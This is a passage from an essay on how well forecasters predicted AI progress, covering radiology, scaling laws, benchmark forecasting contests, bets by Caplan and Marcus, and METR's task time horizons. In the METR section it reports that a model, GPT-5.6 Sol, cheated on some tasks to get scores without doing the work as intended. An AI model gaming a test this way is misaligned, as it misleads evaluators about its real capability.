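At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, according to the fuller quotation in The New Republic, "It might be 10 years". Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage didn't object. He separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about capability, with a deadline of 2021 or 2026. The advice makes sense only if hospitals also adopt the technology quickly and then need fewer doctors.

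The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimates in its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* that the health service has 32% fewer senior radiologists than it needs. Over the previous five years, demand for complex scans grew by 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%.

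If radiology training had stopped in 2016, as Hinton advised, new radiologists would have stopped arriving around 2022, because training takes five or six years. The American College of Radiology reports that 2.5% of radiologists left the workforce in 2022. At that rate, four years without newcomers would have cut the workforce by about a tenth while caseloads were rising. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists will work with AI.

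### How good the machines became

Hinton was partly right about image analysis. In 2017 the program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, points out that most such programs can be used for only one question about one kind of image, so doing even part of a radiologist's daily work would take dozens of them. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

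Test results had already proved badly misleading for an earlier technology, simple pattern-detecting software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms more accurately with the software. By 2010, American clinics were using such software on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

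The best evidence that newer systems do better comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening in 105,934 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Women were randomly assigned either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

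These percentages depend on two counts: cancers found at screening, and "interval" cancers that doctors diagnose later, before the next screening is due. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and 1.55 more per 1,000 appeared in the interval:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI, the figures were 5.0 for cancers found at screening and 1.76 for interval cancers. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the AI group would still have scored 78%. The 12% fall in interval cancers was too small to rule out chance, so the trial doesn't settle how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm if screening had missed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the benefit as probably real, because most of the extra tumors were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph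 nodes.

The trial also cut the number of readings by 44%. If every mammogram got either one reading or two, about 88% got only one. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so the trial shows that AI can replace most second readings in breast screening, but not that it can replace radiologists entirely.

### Why the job survived

Even a program that reads scans perfectly would face legal and financial obstacles. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Insurers that cover doctors against malpractice claims often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program can harm many patients at once. Mousa describes an exception, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis and rejects poor photographs, and its maker promises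 to cover the clinic's losses from its errors.

Radiologists also do much more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. If AI halved the reading time, the total work per scan would fall by 18%. American caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so if the other duties grew in step with the number of scans, the total would be

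0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025

or slightly more work than before. If AI did all the reading, the total would be 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80, a fifth less work, which would be a serious cut but not the end of the profession.

A commenter on Mousa's article objected that the 2012 study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. The objection is fair, because those jobs are much more exposed to automation. About a tenth of Britain's senior radiologists now work mainly for companies that read scans remotely, more than twice as many as five years earlier.

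Mousa also argues that faster reading creates more demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a Vancouver hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Waiting times fell, doctors ordered more scans, and no radiologists lost their jobs over the switch. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

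This explains the 2000s better than the years since Hinton's remark, because AI doesn't seem to have made reading much faster in ordinary hospitals. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI. Of those that use it to interpret images, 13% told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and most of the others saw no change. Some of these tools were new and may save time later. But AI that saves so little time can't have caused much of the recent growth in demand, which comes more from aging populations and medical guidelines that call for more scans.

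Hinton's capability forecast was right for some narrow tasks but too early for image reading as a whole. Hospitals have adopted AI, but mostly to assist radiologists. The expected effect on jobs, which was the only reason to stop training radiologists, hasn't appeared.

Some of the obstacles may be starting to ease. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that in September 2026 the company Vara won European certification, covering 32 countries, for software that reports normal mammograms without radiologist review. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes this view and disputes it.

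Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist who spoke to Issue Number One (2026), thinks medical AI is closer to where driverless cars were in 2010 than to where they are now. He says early driverless cars needed twice as many people as ordinary ones. Taken literally, his comparison puts radiology more than eight years behind cars. That gap may be about right for a radiologist's whole job, but it looks too long for routine breast screening in Europe. The next delay there is likely to come from hospitals deciding whether to use software like Vara's and insurers deciding whether to cover it.

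## 2020 to 2024: language models move faster than forecasters expected

While carmakers were missing their deadlines, language models began to reach milestones earlier than forecasters had predicted. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text. By 2020, developers could work out how much better a larger model would be at this, but not what else it could do.

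### Scaling laws and sudden skills

Developers measure a model's prediction error by its loss. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, turn it into a negative logarithm, and average over a large amount of text, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the model, its training data or the computation grows. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of data, the curve is

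L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling the parameter count *N* multiplies the loss by 0.95, whatever the starting size. Cotra's biological anchors relied on relationships of this kind. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 for GPT-2's size and 1.6 for GPT-3's, so the typical probability given to the right token rises from about 10% to 20%.

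That forecast is exact, but nobody could tell from it whether the larger model would be able to add. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. The paper compares predicting a specific ability to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting a season's. The loss is an average over every kind of text, and sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can learn to add while the average hardly changes.

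Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, because mistakes compound over the steps of an answer as they do over a long task. If an answer counts only when all five steps are right, a model that gets each step right 40% of the time scores 1%. At 80% per step it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on multiple-choice exams, using measures that give credit for partial progress, and the scores still began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold.

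Either way, forecasters don't know in advance where the threshold is or how reliable each step will be. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that most individual skills have no predictable scaling law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also reports that models trained on the same data have the same skills once they reach the same loss. So the loss seems to determine what a model can do, but researchers mostly have to train the model to find out what that is.

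### Steinhardt's contest

Competition mathematics became the best-known case. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 high school contest problems. The best model scored 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist scored 90%.

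Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger raised its score on the MATH benchmark only from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to roughly 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this figure, called it impractical, and concluded that strong results would need new algorithms.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create MATH, and his group asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

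| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing pictures altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

For MATH, the pace ratio was

(50.3 − 6.9) ÷ (12.7 − 6.9) ≈ 7.5

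The forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it even then.

The size of this miss depends partly on luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been an overstatement. The forecasts for later years would still have been far too low.

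These forecasters may have been careless, or Hypermind's software may have contributed to their errors by limiting how wide a range they could give. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been above the top of his range. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

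Steinhardt suspects that typical machine learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The history of other benchmarks might have been a better guide. One reader of his results pointed to LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

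The second year went better for the forecasters who had changed their methods. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast, which he made by listing the ways accuracy might rise and estimating how much each would add. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that this result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt notes that two results are not many, but they suggest that forecasters could correct the error within a year if they tried.

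### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on one of the threats.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the combined groups argued about their differences and forecast again. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side changed the other's views much in four months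 of discussion.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
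| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models improved all four results, so the errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

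Part of the forecasters' error came from outdated information. Steinhardt noticed that in the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They seem not to have known about Minerva's result. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Another participant declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some of what surprised the forecasters in 2023 had therefore already happened inside a company in 2022. The warning had limited effect in the long run, since forecasts by LEAP, the institute's later expert panel, again underestimated progress in mathematics and software in 2026.

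### What else the tournament found

Despite these poor results, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. These results are a good reason to start from the trend on most subjects, but they don't show that a trend line would have worked for AI benchmarks. The line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew for MATH was wrong by a far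 larger factor than any human forecast.

The tournament's forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, either. They expected much more progress in climate technology than there was:

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

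The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to general optimism as well as knowledge of AI. Moving all experts' dates earlier because of the AI results would have made the climate forecasts worse.

A separate tournament on Metaculus suggests that forecasters' errors also depend on the type of AI question. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices. These results seem to show AI capabilities advancing faster than their effects, but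 Prieto is cautious about this reading because some of the questions had little to do with AI, such as a set about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

The tournament's organizers had also hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With 38 questions, and correlated results on the AI ones, there may be too little information to rank people well. For now, the scores don't show whether the people most worried about AI are better or worse forecasters than the rest.

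More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Caplan's bet on economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who was sceptical about AI progress, gave ChatGPT a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labor economics. In January 2023, he announced in *AI Bet!* a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade it like a student. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five of them. Another economist can rule on whether the grading was fair.

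Caplan argued from a base rate, or how often something has happened in similar cases. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. He later wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029.

Three months after the D, GPT-4 got an A on Caplan's midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 points out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class, and admitted, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He didn't concede, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. To check whether the model had memorized his published answers, he gave it a new exam in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. It scored 74 out of 90, and 50 was enough for an A.

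GPT-4 did much worse on other economists' exams. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a University of Rochester economist gave it a test made from recent final exams, and it scored 4 out of 90. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett wrote that he wasn't yet sure the model could win the bet, which required As on five out of six exams.

Still, Caplan had clearly expected slower progress. His base rate, a 95% failure rate for grand promises, was probably the wrong one for this bet. Technologies disappoint people mostly in their effects, such as profits or productivity, while the bet was about a capability. The failure rate is weak evidence of how fast a program will improve at exams it can already partly answer. One of his readers objected more generally that anyone who always applies this base rate will usually be right but will miss every technology that does change the world.

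### Marcus's two essays

In 2022 Gary Marcus published two essays on the limits of deep learning, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus and *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* in Scientific American. The essays make many separate claims, though people often treat them as entirely right or entirely wrong.

| Claim in 2022 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
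| Scaling may already be near its limits, including on reasoning | The MATH record rose from about 7% to 69.6% by June 2023, and AI reached Olympiad gold level in 2025 | Wrong |
| Deep learning struggles even with arithmetic | The 69.6% on MATH was without a calculator | True then, soon out of date |
| Image models confuse a red cube on a blue cube with the reverse | A model passed a test of similar skills in June 2025 | True for about three years |
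| Scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever | Many individual skills don't follow one | Held |
| Radiology software works alongside radiologists and doesn't replace them | Still true of nearly all their work | Held |
| Investment will dry up unless AI becomes reliable | AI still makes mistakes, but investment grew | Wrong so far |
| Human-level AI is likely decades away | People disagree about the test | Open |

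The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has held up worst. Nautilus published the essay on 10 March 2022, 16 weeks before Minerva. Marcus wrote only that deep learning "may" be running into limits, and Minerva's score came from extra mathematical training as well as size, but Minerva was still a deep learning system.

Marcus also argued that AI would need hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of ordinary software. His critics usually give this argument too little credit. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH in August 2023, and running code, which is a form of symbol manipulation, clearly helped. Marcus was less right about how much AI would have to rely on symbols, since the neural network wrote the code itself and models without such help also kept improving.

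Image models improved more slowly than some optimists expected. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that within three years a model would get every element right in at least three of five complicated scenes. He claimed victory after three months, but an independent judge disagreed, and two newer models failed in January 2024. Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT's 4o model passed in June 2025, winning him the bet in its last month.

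### Why the forecasts were too late

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while nearly every problem is too hard, quickly as many problems become solvable, and slowly again near 100%. If p is the share of problems solved, the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), grow by the same factor each year in a simple S-curve.

Suppose a score goes from 3.5% to 7% in a year. A forecaster who extrapolates in a straight line adds 3.5 points a year and expects the score to reach 50% in another 12 years. On the S-curve, the odds have roughly doubled, and if they keep doubling each year, the score reaches 50% in about three and a half years. Forecasters looking at the flat early part of the curve will therefore tend to predict a long wait just when the score is about to rise quickly.

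This explains only some of the error on MATH. If the two GPT-2 scores are points on an S-curve, the model size needed to score 40% falls from 10³⁵ parameters to about 10¹⁹, which is still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3. The rest of the error came from assuming that only model size would change. Minerva had trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material, and it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had tried having models write out solutions, but this lowered the models' scores. They were right that progress would take more than larger models, but the methods it needed arrived in little over a year.

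Forecasters also tended to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. Steinhardt found the forecast of 50% on MATH by 2025 startling partly because most people would score lower. A mathematician who read Steinhardt's results in 2022 said he would be extremely surprised if AI could replace him before it won Olympiad gold. But gold medals are hard for people largely because they take rare talent and years of practice, and a model can practice on far more problems than any student. Contest problems are also unusually good training material because they have definite answers and many worked solutions.

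Forecasters can overestimate progress just as easily. In Steinhardt's contest, AI did worse than forecast on one of the four benchmarks, adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can name ordinary things like cats and trucks in pictures with changes a person would hardly notice.

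## 2025 and 2026: claims that autonomous agents were about to arrive

In 2025 the debate about timelines turned to agents, and the deadlines became much shorter. Simon had made predictions ten or twenty years ahead, but the heads of AI companies were making them about the current year or even the next six months, so most of their deadlines have already passed.

### Three claims from 2025

In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In March, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. In October, in the interview in which he put AGI ten years away, Karpathy said instead that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents, because they still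 couldn't learn on the job or use a computer dependably.

| Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Coding agents sold well, general-purpose ones didn't | Right for programming |
| Altman: agents materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | No clear productivity gain outside the technology industry by October 2026 | Overstated |
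| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | True of some teams at AI companies, not of programmers in general | Overstated |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | AI writes most code at the leading AI companies | Overstated |
| Karpathy: working agents take about a decade | About 2035 | Coding agents became useful within months | Open, but too late for coding |

Altman was right that agents would start work, at least in software. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025. Agents for everyday errands, such as the one OpenAI released that July, struggled to find regular users. Altman was too early about the effect of agents on output, although he said only that it might happen.

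Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said his 90% prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But most people who heard him in March would have assumed he meant programmers in general, and on that reading he was clearly wrong.

The 90% figure also implies a smaller speedup than it might seem to. Suppose a programmer spends a third of the day writing code, and AI does 90% of that writing instantly. The day's work then takes 70% as long, so the programmer is about 1.4 times as fast. Checking the AI's code reduces that gain.

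Karpathy called the agents of October 2025 unready, but he changed his mind about coding about two months later. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing most of his code himself in November to leaving most of it to agents in December. This doesn't refute his estimate for agents in general, since programming is unusually easy to check automatically.

### How METR times a task

People on both sides of this argument cite the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

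METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary kind. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

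P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2.

The curve is shallow, so the reported time horizon depends heavily on which success rate is quoted. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and just over one hour at 80%. A β of about 0.53 reproduces both. With that value, the model would complete 66% of tasks that take a person four hours and 26% of tasks that take a person 100 hours.

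METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered some of the figures. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the values for models up to Opus 4.6:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
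| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours, the limit of the test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Between 11 and 270 hours |

The measure breaks down in the last two rows. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the 12-hour estimate was uncertain. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

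GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because the model cheated on some tasks, getting the score without doing the work as intended. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

### How fast the horizon grows

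The horizon's growth rate has attracted more attention than its length. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January of that year and recalculated the rate. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

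Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, requires 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, that would happen in early 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days and in early 2028 with one of 196 days. Part of the apparent speedup since 2023 comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. People had attempted only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the other 26.

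In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length for people doubles. He found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40, mostly within the range where difficulty hardly changes. Some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024 therefore probably required little improvement, and a forecaster who extends that trend assumes that there are similar ranges at longer task lengths.

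### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the sample of people it timed is small and biased. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and few of them penalize mistakes. The people it timed were also new to each project, so METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would need. A task METR rates at two hours would take a new hire about that long, but may take someone who knows the code much less time.

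In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that software isn't general intelligence. Both points are fair, but METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. A stricter standard therefore delays a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. For Opus 4.6, the two horizons differed by a factor of 14, or nearly four doublings, which would take 15 months at a doubling time of four months.

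The most serious challenge comes from data on ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures published by OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

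One objection is that some of the jobs in these companies' data may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a file, no model can reach an 80% success rate at any job length. This could explain much of the gap in the horizon's level, but it explains the slower growth less well. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation, whereas a fixed share of impossible requests below one fifth would shorten the horizon without slowing its doubling. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of both companies.

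METR has started testing messier work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results for public models on a new set of tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Progress on tasks a computer can check remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

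### The developers who were slower with AI

METR also ran a randomized trial, which measured something closer to what employers care about. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial found that AI had increased their time by 19%. Coding uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, so they believed their uplift was 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25, while the measured uplift was 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84. They were wrong even about whether AI was helping, which is a good reason to be suspicious of surveys in which staff estimate their own speedup.

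The result applied to programmers who knew their code thoroughly and used the tools of early 2025. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated a speedup instead. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect.

These figures are probably too low. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that programmers held back some work from the study because they expected AI to speed it up and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one job no longer measures their output. As AI gets more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes it harder for this kind of trial to compare work done with and without AI.

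### The AI Digest survey

Most AI forecasters don't run companies and have less reason to exaggerate. Starting at the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict a set of results for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. The group was fairly junior and expected rapid progress. About three-quarters of them thought machines that outperform people at every task would have more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

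| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
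| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

The survey's benchmark forecasts were far better than the Hypermind forecasters' in 2022. The timing helped a little, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and the top score on SWE-Bench to 71.7%. The SWE-Bench pace ratio falls to 0.56 when measured from that higher score. Some forecasters underestimated Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

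The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8 times. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

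Revenue measures deployment better than it measures effects, because companies can pay for AI before they benefit from it. Still, this result goes against the usual pattern, in which capability arrives on time and use lags behind. People who were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone underestimated how much customers would buy.

The survey can't show whose long-run timeline to trust. Respondents who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but were no more accurate. Two people can also agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what a job involves. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argued it was several decades away.

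### Situational Awareness

Two long documents did the most to spread the idea that AI would take over AI research by 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the first, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", using "AGI" to mean models that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

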